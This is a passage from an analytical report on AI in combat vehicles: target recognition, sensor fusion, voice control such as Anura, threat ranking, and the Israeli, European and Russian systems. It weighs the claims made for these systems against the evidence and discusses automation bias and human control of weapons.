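The software could also be expensive to keep. In April 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a study of how the government buys AI. Biometric Update reports that Army officials in the study put some proposed licence fees for the XM30's AI at around $300,000 per vehicle per year. UNN's *The United States is preparing a replacement for the Bradley* (2026) reports that the Army expects to order 108 vehicles by 2031. At that price, their fees would total about $32.4 million a year. The Army may negotiate lower fees, but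 some recurring cost is unavoidable because a model's reliability can decline over time and somebody has to keep checking it, as GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) explains.

### One display for several sensors

For the Lynx, the defence technology company Anduril is building a display called the Common Tactical Picture. It combines data from sensors on the vehicle and elsewhere into one labelled map of the crew's surroundings. American Rheinmetall compares it to the screens that connect a phone to a car. It has buttons large enough for a finger, shallow menus and the NATO symbols that crews already know, and it also shows fuel and ammunition.

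In an older vehicle, radar contacts and camera images appear on separate screens, and someone has to work out whether they show the same thing. Software that merges the feeds compares the position, time and movement of each contact. If a radar contact and a warm dot in the camera image lie in the same direction and move together, the software treats them as one object and can take its distance from the radar and its label from the camera.

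Merging sensor data can also remove many false alarms. Suppose a radar and a camera each detect 95 per cent of drones and each raise a false alarm on 5 per cent of harmless objects. If their errors are unrelated and the software alerts only when both sensors respond, false alarms fall to 0.25 per cent (5 per cent of 5 per cent), while detection falls to about 90 per cent. If it alerts when either responds, detection rises to 99.75 per cent, but false alarms almost double to 9.75 per cent. If the errors are related, requiring both sensors to respond removes fewer false alarms, because an object such as a large bird might trigger both.

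A merged picture also hides disagreement between sensors. A commander with two screens can notice that the radar has a contact where the camera has nothing, which may be his first clue that something is wrong. On a single map he gets one symbol with one label, unless the designers have added a way to see what each sensor recorded. American Rheinmetall does not describe such a function. The company promises that crews will act "in seconds instead of minutes", without citing a test, and that they will "react instinctively rather than pause to think or calculate". That is an excellent aim for tasks like finding the fuel gauge, but when a crew is deciding whether a contact is hostile, the pause is when they would catch a wrong label.

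### Sensors that look for drones

GAO published a second study in October 2026, covering ten of the more than 300 AI projects under way at the Pentagon, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). One example is the XM30. The Russian state broadcaster Vesti, relaying a news agency's summary of the study, reports that the Army intends to give the vehicle AI sensors that search for and track enemy drones in real time, so that soldiers can respond quickly. In that description, people decide how to respond.

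A Congressional Research Service report of September 2026 found it unclear whether the XM30 will have its own counter-drone capability, according to The Vanguard USA. Both manufacturers expect the Army to hold a separate competition for one and add it to the winning vehicle later. The Pentagon is also considering using the 50-millimetre cannon against drones, according to UNN.

Another vehicle could do some of the watching for drones. General Dynamics is showing M-SHORAD Increment 4, an air-defence system with a machine gun, a scout drone, an exploding drone and a counter-drone system. Its program manager told Military Times that it is partly meant to reduce the mental burden on soldiers. A dedicated crew could watch the sky full time, but only for nearby vehicles it could protect. An XM30 that had lost contact with that crew would still need its own way of detecting drones.

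### Why a drone is a different problem from a tank

A small drone gives the software much less visual detail than a tank does. A drone 30 centimetres across looks as small at 500 metres as a seven-metre tank does at nearly 12 kilometres. At that size it may cover only a few pixels, and its movement can be a better clue than its shape. This is a good reason to track it over many frames before labelling it, though tracking takes time.

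There is often little of it. Suppose a drone flies straight at the vehicle at 25 metres per second, or 90 kilometres an hour, and the sensors pick it up at 500 metres. The crew has 20 seconds for everything, including the response. If five arrive together, that is four seconds each, even if aiming takes no time at all. A tank waiting at the edge of a wood may stay there for minutes while the commander studies it and asks the next platoon by radio whose it is. (If the tank is already turning its gun towards him, he may have less time than with a drone.)

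The consequences of a mistake also differ. A wrongly identified truck has people in it, but a small drone does not, so a crew that shoots down a friendly one destroys only equipment, and a crew that shoots at a bird wastes only ammunition. If a missed attack drone does 100 units of harm (*L*) and a wasted shot does one (*c*), the formula *c*/(*c* + *L*) implies that the crew should fire whenever the chance of a real attack is above about one per cent. But if the object might be a friendly helicopter with people aboard, and losing it would be as bad as losing the vehicle, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. The software's ability to tell a small drone from a crewed aircraft therefore matters more than its ability to tell a drone from a bird.

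The low threshold is also justified only if the shot is harmless, and cannon shells that miss can land on a village. The harm from a false alarm therefore depends partly on the weapon, and a crew could reasonably accept weaker evidence for taking cover than for firing a 50-millimetre gun over houses.

Telling whose drone it is may be harder than telling whose tank it is. Both sides in Ukraine fly some of the same drone models, just as both use the T-72, and American vehicles will also launch their own drones. The Wolf is to carry the Switchblade 300, a small drone that explodes on its target, and an XM30 might easily detect one that the next vehicle in its platoon had just launched. To tell friendly drones from enemy ones, the software would need reports of where the friendly ones are, and those reports depend on the radio.

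A commander can check a suspected tank by looking at it, but he may get only one glance at a fast drone, as a speck, so his approval would add very little. His useful decisions come earlier, when he can say whether friendly aircraft are in the area, which part of the sky is open for firing and which weapon the crew may use. This resembles the choice to switch on an active protection system. These settings give him real control as long as somebody keeps them up to date, but they fail if a helicopter arrives after he has marked the sky as clear.

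### Whether software can stand in for the third crew member

The case for a two-person crew instead of three is that cameras and software can cover every direction for hours, which three soldiers can't do without tiring. If aiming is also mostly automatic, much of the gunner's work is gone. Two people with good equipment might well notice more than three with ordinary sights, and one fewer person is at risk of being killed when the vehicle is hit. American Rheinmetall argues that crews who spend less time managing screens have more time for decisions.

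The objection to cutting the crew from three to two is that it leaves fewer people to catch the software's mistakes. Because the driver is usually busy driving, a moving Bradley has two people who can check alerts, the commander and the gunner, but a moving XM30 has only the commander.

If the software raises six alerts a minute and each takes five seconds to check, checking them takes 30 seconds of every minute. A Bradley's commander and gunner could split that into 15 seconds each, but the XM30's commander would spend half his time on it while also choosing the route, talking on the radio and directing the gun. At twelve alerts a minute, he would have no time for anything else. He would probably start accepting labels without looking, a form of automation bias caused more by workload than by misplaced trust. The infantry in the back could help by watching the camera feeds, but only until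 they get out when the fighting starts.

Better software would ease this by raising fewer false alerts. But fewer errors can also make people less watchful, and a lone commander has nobody beside him to question a wrong identification. In Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said of military AI in general that soldiers must recognise when it is wrong to delegate a decision, and not default to a machine's judgment. He wants rigorous testing and training so that they know where a system stops being reliable. Such training would help an XM30 commander a good deal, but it would not give him more time.

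If ATLAS had failed on an Abrams, the crew of four would have gone back to searching and aiming by hand, as they were trained to do. The XM30 has a crew of two, who would have to do the work of three if a power fault or damaged camera disabled the recognition software. They would be working from seats in the hull with whatever cameras they had left. The Army can correct a bad model with an update, and easy updates are one of the XM30's main selling points, but an update can't add a gunner's station.

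The trials at Fort Hood could test much of this before the Army picks a design. Crews of two could fight the same mock battles as Bradley crews of three, with the recognition software on in some runs and off in others. The staff could plant wrong labels, as they did in the ATLAS simulator, and count how many each crew caught. The Army has not announced any such comparison.

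## Anura: voice control of vehicle systems without control of the gun

Anura is software that turns a soldier's spoken request into commands for radios, cameras, displays and drones. Two former Lockheed Martin employees founded its American developer, Primordial Labs, in 2021. On 7 October 2026 the company announced an agreement with General Dynamics Land Systems, the maker of the Abrams, to bring Anura to combat vehicles. Unlike ATLAS and BAE's software, which help a crew find targets, Anura would help it run much of the other equipment on board, though the companies have reportedly not given it control of the gun.

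### The agreement of October 2026

The announcement by General Dynamics Land Systems and its partner names the Abrams and "our next-generation combat vehicles". Centrum.cz, a Czech news site, also lists the XM30 and the Stryker, a wheeled armoured vehicle. A crew would state a goal and any limits on how to reach it, and Anura would operate the sensors, displays, communications and uncrewed systems needed. Anura uses only on-board processing, so it would keep working under jamming, but jamming could block the reports and drone commands it sends.

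Centrum.cz reports that no prototype of the XM30 or the M1E3 carries Anura yet. According to Sky News Arabia's *الدبابات تسمع وتنفذ.. تقنية جديدة تغير ساحة القتال*, Jeff Norman, General Dynamics Land Systems' strategy director, told Axios that voice control should arrive in future upgrade packages as the company learns from soldiers' trials. He believes it is the first attempt of its kind for the Army's ground combat vehicles. Singsit (2026), in *GDLS and Primordial Labs partner on natural language vehicle control*, writes only that the companies have agreed "to explore" the technology. The announcement mentions no Army order or delivery date.

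The main reason for the project is that crews are shrinking, to two people in the XM30, while the amount of equipment grows. Mediafax's *Cum se transformă armata americană* reports that a new Army command has until 2028 to bring robotic systems into six key formations, including armoured ones. Chip.pl's *Cześć Abrams, rozwal wrogi czołg* (2026) argues that speech is a good way to handle the crew's simplest tasks because it leaves the hands and eyes free. That is true, but a commander already spends much of a fight talking to his crew and, by radio, to his platoon, and Anura would give him more to say.

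The companies also promise less training, because one interface would replace a separate set of controls for each new device. The reduction is probably smaller than this suggests, because crews still have to learn the manual controls in case the voice system fails, and will be worse at them if they seldom use them.

### From a sentence to a command

Primordial Labs has published little about how Anura works, but the usual method for such software is well known. Centrum.cz gives "turn the camera to the north-east" as an example of a request. One program converts the sound into words. Another matches the words to an action on its list, in this case pointing a camera, and picks out the details needed to carry out that action, which engineers call the "intent". If the vehicle has four cameras, the request doesn't specify which one to turn, so the software must either ask the soldier or assume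 he means the one he is already using.

The software has to convert "north-east" into an angle relative to the hull. If the hull's compass heading is 120 degrees, north-east (45 degrees) is 75 degrees to the left. The software sends that angle to the camera and should then check that the camera has moved.

A request to switch to the second radio network is simpler than a report because it has only one detail. For a report, the software has to fill in what the soldier saw, where and when, partly from his words and partly from the vehicle's position and clock.

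Drones can take more elaborate orders. One example from Primordial Labs is an order to follow vehicle seven from the south-east at a distance of 50 metres. Lee Ritholtz, the company's chief executive, told Military Times that Anura breaks such an order into a sequence of instructions, measures their progress and can change them on the way. He called its autonomy "a wrap around other people's autonomy", which suggests that the drone's own autopilot still flies it.

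### Choosing an action instead of writing an answer

A chatbot can write practically anything, so if engineers connected one directly to a radio, it might produce a command that looks right but that the radio doesn't have. Software that only recognises intent has to choose from the actions its engineers gave it, so it can't invent a new one, though it can still choose the wrong one. According to Centrum.cz, Primordial Labs' founder told Breaking Defense that Anura only recognises intent and generates no text. Ritholtz had already said in 2025 that it used no large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

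A fixed list of actions is much easier to test. If Anura had 60 actions, engineers could trigger every one and see what the vehicle did, including at awkward moments. They could not try every sentence, because Ritholtz wants soldiers to phrase a request however they like. Engineers could therefore establish the worst thing a misunderstood request might do, but only estimate how often misunderstandings would happen. Ritholtz says systems that depend on memorised phrases are "doomed to fail", but he does not mention the advantage that people can choose phrases that sound different from one another. The Army gives its own fire commands in a fixed format.

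A fixed list of actions is less useful when a soldier states a whole mission. Spider's Web's *Abrams dostanie głos. Załoga będzie wydawać rozkazy dronom* (2026) describes how the operator would set a goal and the software would divide the work among several subsystems, possibly including drones. Sixty actions can form about 778 million sequences of five (60⁵). Most would be useless or harmless, but nobody can test them all, so engineers would need rules that hold for any sequence, such as a ban on sending a drone outside a set area.

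Fury, from the American start-up Scout AI, goes much further. Jacobs's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* describes a test in California that began with a typed command phrase. A model with more than 100 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) planned the mission and passed parts of it to smaller models on a ground vehicle and drones. One drone then destroyed an unarmed truck, without human intervention during the mission. According to New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones*, Fury is attractive because a commander can ask it to find a red vehicle and it will work out how, sending other drones to look if necessary.

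Fury can deal with obstacles that its programmers did not foresee, which would be useful in a war. But Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whom Jacobs cites, says it is hard to verify that such models behave reliably. Anura avoids some of that difficulty because it does less, though this advantage shrinks as its developers give it more freedom to plan missions.

### Drones in a park

Most experience with Anura comes from small drones. At a demonstration in Leesburg, Virginia, in early 2025, an operator with a headset and a push-to-talk radio told a quadcopter to climb to 125 feet and move 50 metres north of a soccer goal. Military Times reports that the drone rose and flew off. In *US Army to test UAS, UGV voice control through experimental units*, Roaten describes seeing operators fly two models by voice, one from Teal Drones and one from Skydio.

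Ritholtz told Roaten that soldiers in the 10th Mountain Division and the 3rd Infantry Division would try Anura with three types of small drone in the following months. The company said that the Army would have at least 8,000 licences in 2025 for experiments and training. According to Centrum.cz, the company has held two Army contracts for small-business research. One covered voice command of ground robots and ended in April 2025. The other covered small drones launched from vehicles and ran until July 2026.

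Reporters saw the flights in Leesburg, but the licence count comes only from the company. It is the number of copies the Army could use and does not measure how many soldiers used one or how often their requests worked. Chip.pl mentions a demonstration in which the Black Hornet drone was supposed to work without GPS. Neither Primordial Labs nor the Army appears to have published an error rate from any of these trials.

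A good result in a park is also weak evidence of how the software would work in a tank. The operator in Leesburg could see the drone and notice at once if it went the wrong way, while a crew under armour may have only the drone's camera to go by. Connecting the software to a vehicle's electronics should be the easier part, because General Dynamics Land Systems has already built a prototype reconnaissance vehicle for the Marine Corps whose crew controls drones through on-board software (Taylor, 2025, *TECHNOLOGY UPDATE*).

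### Noise, stress and the wrong word

A moving tank is loud and shakes its crew. New Atlas' *If I could talk to the Main Battle Tank* argues that crews will need helmet microphones like those of helicopter pilots. Tank crews already wear such microphones for the intercom, but these still pick up some noise. The stress of being under fire may be harder to deal with, because it can make speech faster, higher-pitched or clipped. Speech software trained mostly on calm voices would then face the same kind of domain shift as a recognition program in an unfamiliar landscape. Primordial Labs says it built its models for noisy conditions.

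In an earlier demonstration that Axios described, Anura sounded an alert instead of carrying out an unintelligible command, according to Centrum.cz. That is the right response, but a command that the software misinterprets with high confidence is more dangerous. If a soldier asks a drone to stay 50 metres from a vehicle and the software registers 15, both distances are valid, so nothing triggers an alert. Requiring a higher confidence score before the software acts would prevent some of these errors, but the crew would have to repeat commands more often.

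The usual remedy is for the software to show or read back what it is about to do and wait for approval. But confirming every request would waste much of the time that voice control is meant to save. In an invented example, a crew makes 200 requests a day and the software gets 3 per cent of them, or six, wrong. If each confirmation takes three seconds, confirming all 200 takes ten minutes a day, and the crew may well start approving without listening.

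If only 20 of the 200 requests could do serious harm, confirming just those takes one minute. The software will get an average of 0.6 of them wrong each day. A crew that catches nine in ten of these errors will let one through about every 17 days, while a crew that approves by habit and catches only half will let one through about every three days. The confirmation step therefore depends heavily on the crew's attention, and asking for confirmation less often is one way to maintain it.

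Somebody outside the crew might also try to give commands. Researchers have shown that voice systems in general can accept commands their users never spoke. Centrum.cz calls this the weakest point of the project, since Primordial Labs has not said how it protects Anura. The company may have good reasons to keep the details secret, but it could still let outsiders test the protection and publish the results. Asking the crew to confirm commands would help too, because they would see a request that none of them had made.

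### Where control of the gun begins

The evidence that the companies excluded fire control is weaker than the evidence for what Anura would operate. Their announcement doesn't mention fire control. It introduces its list of systems with "such as", so the list may be incomplete, and it quotes a General Dynamics vice president who expects voice control to help bring "greater lethality with a smaller crew size". The claim of exclusion comes from Centrum.cz, which reports that Anura cannot carry out a spoken order to shoot because it is not meant to control the gun at all. According to the site, the companies' reason is that communications, sensors, displays and drone control are easy to verify and certify as safe, while firing is not. The site quotes nobody on either point, so both are second-hand.

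The reason is plausible. Pulling a trigger is a simpler action than filling in a report, so the difficulty must lie in showing that the software will practically never fire when nobody asked it to. One error in 10,000 requests would be acceptable for a radio but not for a tank gun. Commanders also say "fire" to their gunners in every engagement, and a microphone would pick up the word even when nobody was addressing the software.

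Denying Anura control of the gun is a real protection, because a misunderstood sentence cannot fire it. But people decide to fire based on what they see and what others tell them, and Anura would handle both kinds of information.

A spoken request to turn the gunner's main sight would also turn the gun. The companies could keep voice control separate from the gun by limiting it to the other cameras. Even then, a crew that asked for a view to the north-east and got one to the east could mistake a friendly tank there for the enemy it was expecting.

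An error in a contact report may lead others to fire on the wrong target. If a soldier reports "possibly a tank" at a road junction and the form has no place for doubt, the report will read "tank". An error in the location would be just as serious. The people who read the report can't see the junction, and they may order a fire mission based on what they read. A good confirmation screen would therefore show the location on a map and keep the soldier's "possibly".

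Drones raise the hardest problem, because some of them are weapons. General Dynamics Land Systems also makes PERCH 2.0, which lets the crew of an Abrams or a Stryker launch the exploding Switchblade 300 drone from under armour. Military Times' *General Dynamics showcases Wolf XM30, new counter-drone systems at AUSA* (2026) reports that soldiers at Fort Hood are testing one prototype and that three more are on the way. Nobody has announced that Anura will control PERCH, but the companies' list includes "uncrewed systems", and a Switchblade is one. Ordering it to fly somewhere and strike doesn't involve the vehicle's gun, so a rule that excludes only the vehicle's fire control system might not cover those orders.

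Another proposal limited which decisions the AI could make instead of which equipment it could control. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic entered a Pentagon competition with a plan for its model Claude to turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions for a drone swarm. The Decoder's *Anthropic pitched Claude for Pentagon drone swarm competition*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the plan excluded autonomous targeting and weapons decisions by AI and let people monitor the system and shut it down. Anthropic did not win. A limit on decisions covers an exploding drone as well as a gun, but an inspector would find it harder to check than whether the AI is connected to the trigger.

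The two approaches would work better together. The companies could leave out the connection to the gun and also require separate manual approval for any request that would launch an armed drone or direct one at a target. "Follow vehicle seven" would then need approval for a Switchblade but not for a camera drone, provided the software had the right record of which drone was which.

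## Israeli, European and Russian vehicles

Israel has issued a tank with target-finding software to regular units and used it in war, which the US Army did not do with ATLAS. The first battalion received the tank, the Merkava Mk 4 Barak, in September 2023, a few weeks before the war in Gaza began. European companies are still testing their software or installing it on the first vehicles. Russian officials have made the boldest claims, including one about a tank that chooses its own targets, but the functions a Russian gunner has described are aiming aids.

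### What the Barak's crew sees

The Barak has much the same hull, engine and armour as the older Merkava 4, and most of the changes are in its sensors and software. *Israel starts delivering the 5th Gen Merkava Barak tank* (Valpolini, 2023) gives the fullest public account of these changes. It draws on an interview with Idan Tavor of Elbit Systems, the Israeli company that supplies the tank's gun and much of its electronics.

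Elbit's IronVision helmet shows the tank's commander pictures from cameras all round the vehicle. With the hatches closed, he can turn his head and see what is outside in that direction, with symbols over the objects the software has picked out. His main sight turns with the helmet, according to Lappin and Binnie in *Israel unveils next-generation Barak tank*. Such a display takes a lot of work to get right, because a helmet view can cause vertigo in a 65-ton vehicle that shakes the ground when it fires (The Jerusalem Post, 2023).

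The sights also search automatically. According to Tavor, the software detects objects in every direction, classifies them, merges duplicates when two sensors find the same object, and puts the most interesting ones first. Before the crew acts on one, the commander or gunner has to confirm what it is.

The Algemeiner's *Israel Unveils Its Latest High-Tech Merkava Mk 5* says the sensors would let the tank "independently acquire targets and strike them rapidly". Elbit's account is more specific and probably more accurate. The official announcement, reprinted in Israel National News' *The new 'Barak' tank*, mentions AI that helps locate targets but does not mention automatic firing of the gun.

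Tavor also says that AI has transformed how targets are found, but that clearer screens make the crew's reaction afterwards only somewhat quicker. His account is easier to believe than the Army's claim that ATLAS could handle three targets in the time of one, because it leaves the time for checking roughly unchanged.

Israel kept a crew of four in its Barak tank. Before the tank entered service, Ynetnews reported that the loader, who still handles the ammunition by hand, would help find targets with the new sensors. The XM30's designers added cameras but removed a crew seat, so the Barak has more people to check the software's alerts.

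The system is weaker in how it handles information that leaves the tank. Tavor says the software merges, classifies and ranks what the sensors find, then shares it automatically through TORCH, the Israeli army's command network. According to the official announcement, the tank can add to a "target bank", a stored list of targets that other units can strike. Valpolini writes that the crew confirms an object's identity when somebody wants to act on it, but he doesn't mention a check before the software shares it. A wrong label could therefore reach another unit before anyone in the Barak has looked at it.

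The network also gives more capacity to the vehicles that contribute the most data. This makes sense if those vehicles have the best view, but a tank whose software raises many false alarms also contributes a lot of data.

Some advertised equipment may not be on every tank. Lappin and Binnie noticed that a sensor array called Safir appeared in the ministry's computer-generated video but not on the real tanks in its other video and photographs. Valpolini adds that Fire Weaver, an AI system for linking sensors to weapons, was part of the original plan, but nobody mentioned it at the unveiling.

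### The Barak in Gaza

When Israel unveiled the Barak tank, it planned to use the first ones only for training, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel unveils IDF's new AI-powered 'Barak' super tank*. By December 2023, a company of them was fighting in Gaza. Globes' *Israel's 5G Merkava tank proves itself in Gaza* puts a company at about ten tanks and explains that Israel adjusts new tanks on the battlefield, whereas the US Army would run a long series of trials. Teams from the defence ministry's armoured vehicle directorate watched how the tanks performed in the field and asked crews what to improve.

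This is a quick way to find faults but a poor way to measure the software, because the same battle can't be repeated with the software switched off. The praise in Globes comes from the ministry and its suppliers. The article also credits much of the low casualty count to Trophy, an active protection system that older Merkavas carry too, so a Barak may survive a missile for reasons unrelated to its recognition software.

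Later official evidence also lacks data on how well the software performed. In August 2025, the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel Defense Procurement Committee Approves Approximately $1.5B Plan* (2025) justified building more Baraks and personnel carriers by citing their "combat success" and the more than a million kilometres they drove during the war. That distance is decent evidence that the engines and tracks are durable, but judging the software would require knowing how many of its alerts were right, what it missed and how often crews overruled it. Israel appears to have published none of this.

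*Tactical Lessons from Israel Defense Forces Operations in Gaza, 2023*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, describes conditions that suggest some of the difficulties the Barak's software faces, though it does not assess the tank itself. Once both sides were flying drones, Israel's own electronic protection filled the radio spectrum and interfered with its digital command systems, a problem for a tank meant to share everything it sees. Rubble made it hard for soldiers to describe where a target was. Fighters blended in with civilians, and other civilians were out of sight inside buildings.

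No sighting system can do the last of these. The Jerusalem Post's example of good filtering is software that ignores a bush and flags a person with a rocket launcher. Such filtering is useful, but the hard cases in Gaza were people with no visible weapon.

The army has also gone back to putting more people around its tanks. i24NEWS (2026) reports that about 20 per cent of the Armoured Corps' November 2026 intake will train as light infantry, who will fly drones and look for anti-tank teams for the tank battalions. The corps had similar companies until 2022. Before the Barak entered service, the corps predicted that two of the new tanks could do the work of a platoon or even a company. The return of light infantry suggests that tanks still need help finding threats their sensors can't see, such as those behind buildings, however good the software is.

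### DigitalCrew and the ranking of threats

DigitalCrew, Thales's package of crew aids, detects objects from hot spots and movement. EDR Magazine's *IAV 2026* (2026) explains that this is meant for long watches, since a person's attention drops sharply after tens of minutes. Its tracker keeps an aiming mark on whatever the user selects, according to Calibre Defence's *From man to machine*.

Thales told Janes (2025) that it was integrating DigitalCrew on German Boxer wheeled armoured vehicles for teams that direct artillery and air strikes. It also said a 2024 desert test in the Middle East had been successful, though Janes gives no figures.

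The next step is threat prioritisation, which Thales was still developing in January 2026. Macpherson, the company's head of digital strategy, writes in *Thales’ DigitalCrew® enables the modern soldier to fight faster and smarter* that the software will assess each potential target by its type (such as tank, commercial vehicle or drone) and by whether it is moving towards or away from the vehicle. He told Rozouvan (2026), in *IAV 2026*, that an image full of boxes would overwhelm a crew. Thales is working with the British Army's armoured trials unit to measure how much mental effort the algorithms save, which he admitted is difficult to say at present.

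Ranking targets requires a different kind of judgment from labelling them. A gunner can often check a label by zooming in to see whether the object is a tank. A picture can't show whether a tank driving away matters less than a lighter vehicle coming closer, because that depends on how much harm each could do, how soon, and what the crew is there to protect. In a ranking program, engineers settle much of this in advance, with numbers that the crew may never see.

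Suppose a program gives a tank 10 points and a lighter armoured vehicle 6, and doubles the score of anything that is approaching. Thales has not published its method, and these numbers are invented. A tank driving away scores 10 and a light vehicle driving closer scores 12, so the light vehicle comes first. If the engineers had multiplied by 1.5 instead, the light vehicle would score 9 and the tank would come first. The ranking therefore depends on how much weight the engineers give to approaching vehicles, even when the program identifies every vehicle and its direction of travel correctly.

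A target's direction of travel is also only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. A tank can reverse while still aiming its gun at the crew, and a missile team waiting in a building isn't moving. A vehicle moving away from one tank may be heading for the next platoon.

Crews will find a bad ranking harder to notice than a bad label. If the software draws a box marked "tank" around a tractor, the mistake is visible on the screen. But if it lists twelve objects and the crew only has time to examine the first four, nobody will look at a missile launcher ranked ninth. Labelling errors also affect the ranking, because a lorry mislabelled as a tank moves up the list.

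Ranking targets is still reasonable, because crews with too many targets have to take them in some order, and even an unranked list puts them in one, such as the order in which they appeared. The US Army already tells its crews to engage the most dangerous target first, and software may well apply such a rule more consistently than a frightened gunner. Thales could leave more of the judgment to the crew by letting the commander adjust the weights before a mission and see why an object is at the top. The British trials would be most useful if they also counted the dangerous objects that crews missed because the software ranked them low.

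If Tavor's description is accurate, Barak crews have worked with ranked targets since 2023. The Spanish company Indra's vehicle system goes further and can suggest countermeasures and courses of action, as well as assessing the level of threat and helping to tell friend from foe, according to Janes' *Indra introduces new vehicle situational awareness system*. A crew that accepts such a suggestion is also relying on the system's labels and rankings, because an error in either can make the suggested plan wrong.

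### A tool that names the model

MEGA, software from the small Belgian company IDDEA, is designed to identify the exact model of a vehicle from a photograph or video and look it up in a database of weapons, armour and mobility. Army Recognition's *Belgian IDDEA Launches Onboard AI System for Combat Vehicles* describes a version for installation inside vehicles, which IDDEA announced for Eurosatory 2026, an arms fair in Paris. This version needs no network link, because the user loads the database before a mission and updates it back at base.

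A crew that knows a vehicle is a T-90M, and not just a tank, can judge roughly how far it can shoot and which ammunition might stop it. Looking up these facts is ordinary database work, so nearly all the risk is in recognising the vehicle. If the software got the type right 95 per cent of the time and, when it did, got the model right 80 per cent of the time, it would name the correct model in 76 per cent of cases (0.95 × 0.80). In many of the others it would show the crew accurate facts about the wrong vehicle, which would look much more convincing than a wrong label alone. A careful design would show only "tank" when the software is unsure of the model.

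An offline database also goes out of date during a long mission, and knowing a vehicle's model doesn't establish whose it is. Army Recognition's article gives no test results and names no army that uses MEGA. It uses pictures from IDDEA and ends with the company's stand and telephone number, so it is closer to an advertisement than a review.

### What Russia says and what its crews have

The T-14 Armata is a Russian tank with an unmanned turret and its crew in a protected capsule in the hull. The National Interest's *Russia's Armata Tank* quotes a 2020 remark by Sergei Chemezov, who runs Rostec, the state corporation that makes the tank. He said the crew needed only to point the gun roughly at a target, and that "artificial intelligence elements" would measure the distance and finish the aiming. He was describing what a fire control system does, with some automatic tracking, and he did not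 mention any recognition of what the target is.

In April 2021, Chemezov went much further, telling the news agency TASS that the Armata could operate without a crew and would choose the target itself, while a person would still decide whether to press the button. Popular Science's *Russia is building a tank that can pick its own targets* reports the statement and adds that the tank's combat testing up to then had not included autonomous targeting.

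A tank that works this way still has a human in the loop. Maaike Verbruggen, a researcher in Brussels who spoke to Popular Science, uses a stricter definition, in which the human also selects the target. She fears that the person's role will shrink to pressing a red button. When the tank chooses a single target, it is using an extreme form of ranking, because the crew sees only the top of the list and can approve or reject that target without knowing what came second.

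Samuel Bendett, an American analyst of the Russian military, told the magazine that the defence ministry says such systems cannot function without human input, while its own research institutes discuss full autonomy in combat. Chemezov's assurance is therefore best read as describing Russia's policy in 2021, which could change.

It may not matter much for the Armata, because Russia has never produced it in large numbers. According to www1.ru's *End of the "Armata" era* (2026), by June 2026 the head of Uralvagonzavod, the factory that builds Russia's tanks, was talking about basing the next tank on the older T-90M. He listed AI among the things future tanks would need.

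Russia has the T-90M in service and has used it in Ukraine. According to Báo Mới's *AI sẽ định hình lại năng lực chiến đấu của xe tăng* (2026), a Vietnamese survey of AI in tanks, Vasily Elistratov, who headed the defence ministry's AI department, said in 2023 that new T-90Ms had a system that used AI. He also promised neural-network fire control for tanks that Russia repairs after battle.

A gunner gave www1.ru (2025) a more modest description. When a target moves, a square appears on the thermal image. He presses a button to capture the target, and the system follows it even if it changes course, while the computer enters the range, wind and slope. This is a valuable aid, particularly for a nervous or inexperienced gunner. But nothing he described can distinguish a tank from a tractor, and DigitalCrew's tracker keeps an aiming mark on a selected object in much the same way. Either Elistratov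 meant something the gunner didn't mention, or he was using "AI" loosely, as Báo Mới says developers sometimes do for ordinary automation.

Báo Mới reports that leaked plans for an improved T-90M2 include changes to the fighting compartment, displays and reversing. It says the plans have not been fully verified and do not confirm any use of AI.

One reason for doubt is that, according to Chatham House (2021), a London research institute, American researchers published 42 times as many computer vision papers as Russian researchers between 2010 and 2018, and Russia depended heavily on foreign semiconductor equipment. The institute also advised Western governments not to dismiss Russian military AI. That seems right, because Russian engineers can read the American papers too, and a program that recognizes ten kinds of vehicle doesn't require a world-leading research base. The evidence suggests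 that Russia has shown automatic tracking on a tank in service but has only announced the other capabilities.

China has revealed even less about its Type 100 tank. After a parade in September 2025, state media called the tank highly intelligent, but Báo Mới notes that they published no specifications confirming that it uses AI. The features they announced, such as an unmanned turret, all-round cameras and an active protection system, can all work without AI.

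| Vehicle or product | Function | Status | Stated human role | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkava Mk 4 Barak | Finds, classifies and ranks objects, shows them in the commander's helmet and shares them | In service since September 2023 and in combat in Gaza | Commander or gunner confirms the target's identity | Good for delivery and use. Makers and officials are the only sources on the software, with no error rates |
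| German Boxer with DigitalCrew | Detects, tracks and classifies objects | Integration under way in January 2025 | Crew decides | Company statements and a desert test without figures |
| DigitalCrew threat ranking | Orders targets by type and movement | In development in January 2026 | Crew decides, with the software's advice | Company statements. Work with a British Army trials unit, no results yet |
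| IDDEA's MEGA | Names the vehicle model offline and shows data about it | On offer in 2026, no known army user | Crew or operator uses the answer | Promotional article |
| T-14 Armata | Said to find and choose a target | Claim only. Russia has not mass-produced the tank | A person approves firing | Statements by the head of Rostec. Early combat tests left the function out |
| T-90M | Tracks a selected target and calculates the aim | In service | Crew selects the target and fires | A gunner's account for tracking. For AI, only an official's claim |

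## Ivy Sting: from a recognised tank to an artillery fire mission

The Barak shares what its software finds with the rest of the Israeli army. The US Army is building a network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), in which such a finding can also start an artillery strike. NGC2 is to replace the separate systems that headquarters use for intelligence, artillery, supplies and airspace. The 4th Infantry Division used it at Fort Carson, Colorado, in November 2025 during Ivy Sting 2, one of a series of NGC2 exercises. Software analysing a drone's video picked out a derelict tank on a firing range and marked it as hostile, and soldiers then decided whether to fire howitzers at it.

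A gunner with ATLAS can study an object through his own sight before he fires, but a howitzer crew usually can't see its target, so it depends on the message being right.

### What the message contains and who handles it

A target report needs a location, a time and a label, and any of them can be wrong. A drone works out the location partly from the direction of its camera. If that direction is off by one degree, the reported location of a target two kilometres away is off by about 35 metres. The time matters because a tank driving at 36 kilometres an hour is 1.8 kilometres from the reported place after three minutes.

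A person or program then has to match the report with others. Suppose a drone reports a tank at a crossroads, and four minutes later a scout reports one 300 metres up the road. There may be two tanks, or one that has moved. If the software counts one tank as two, headquarters will overestimate the enemy. If it merges an enemy tank and a friendly one, it may label the friendly tank as an enemy.

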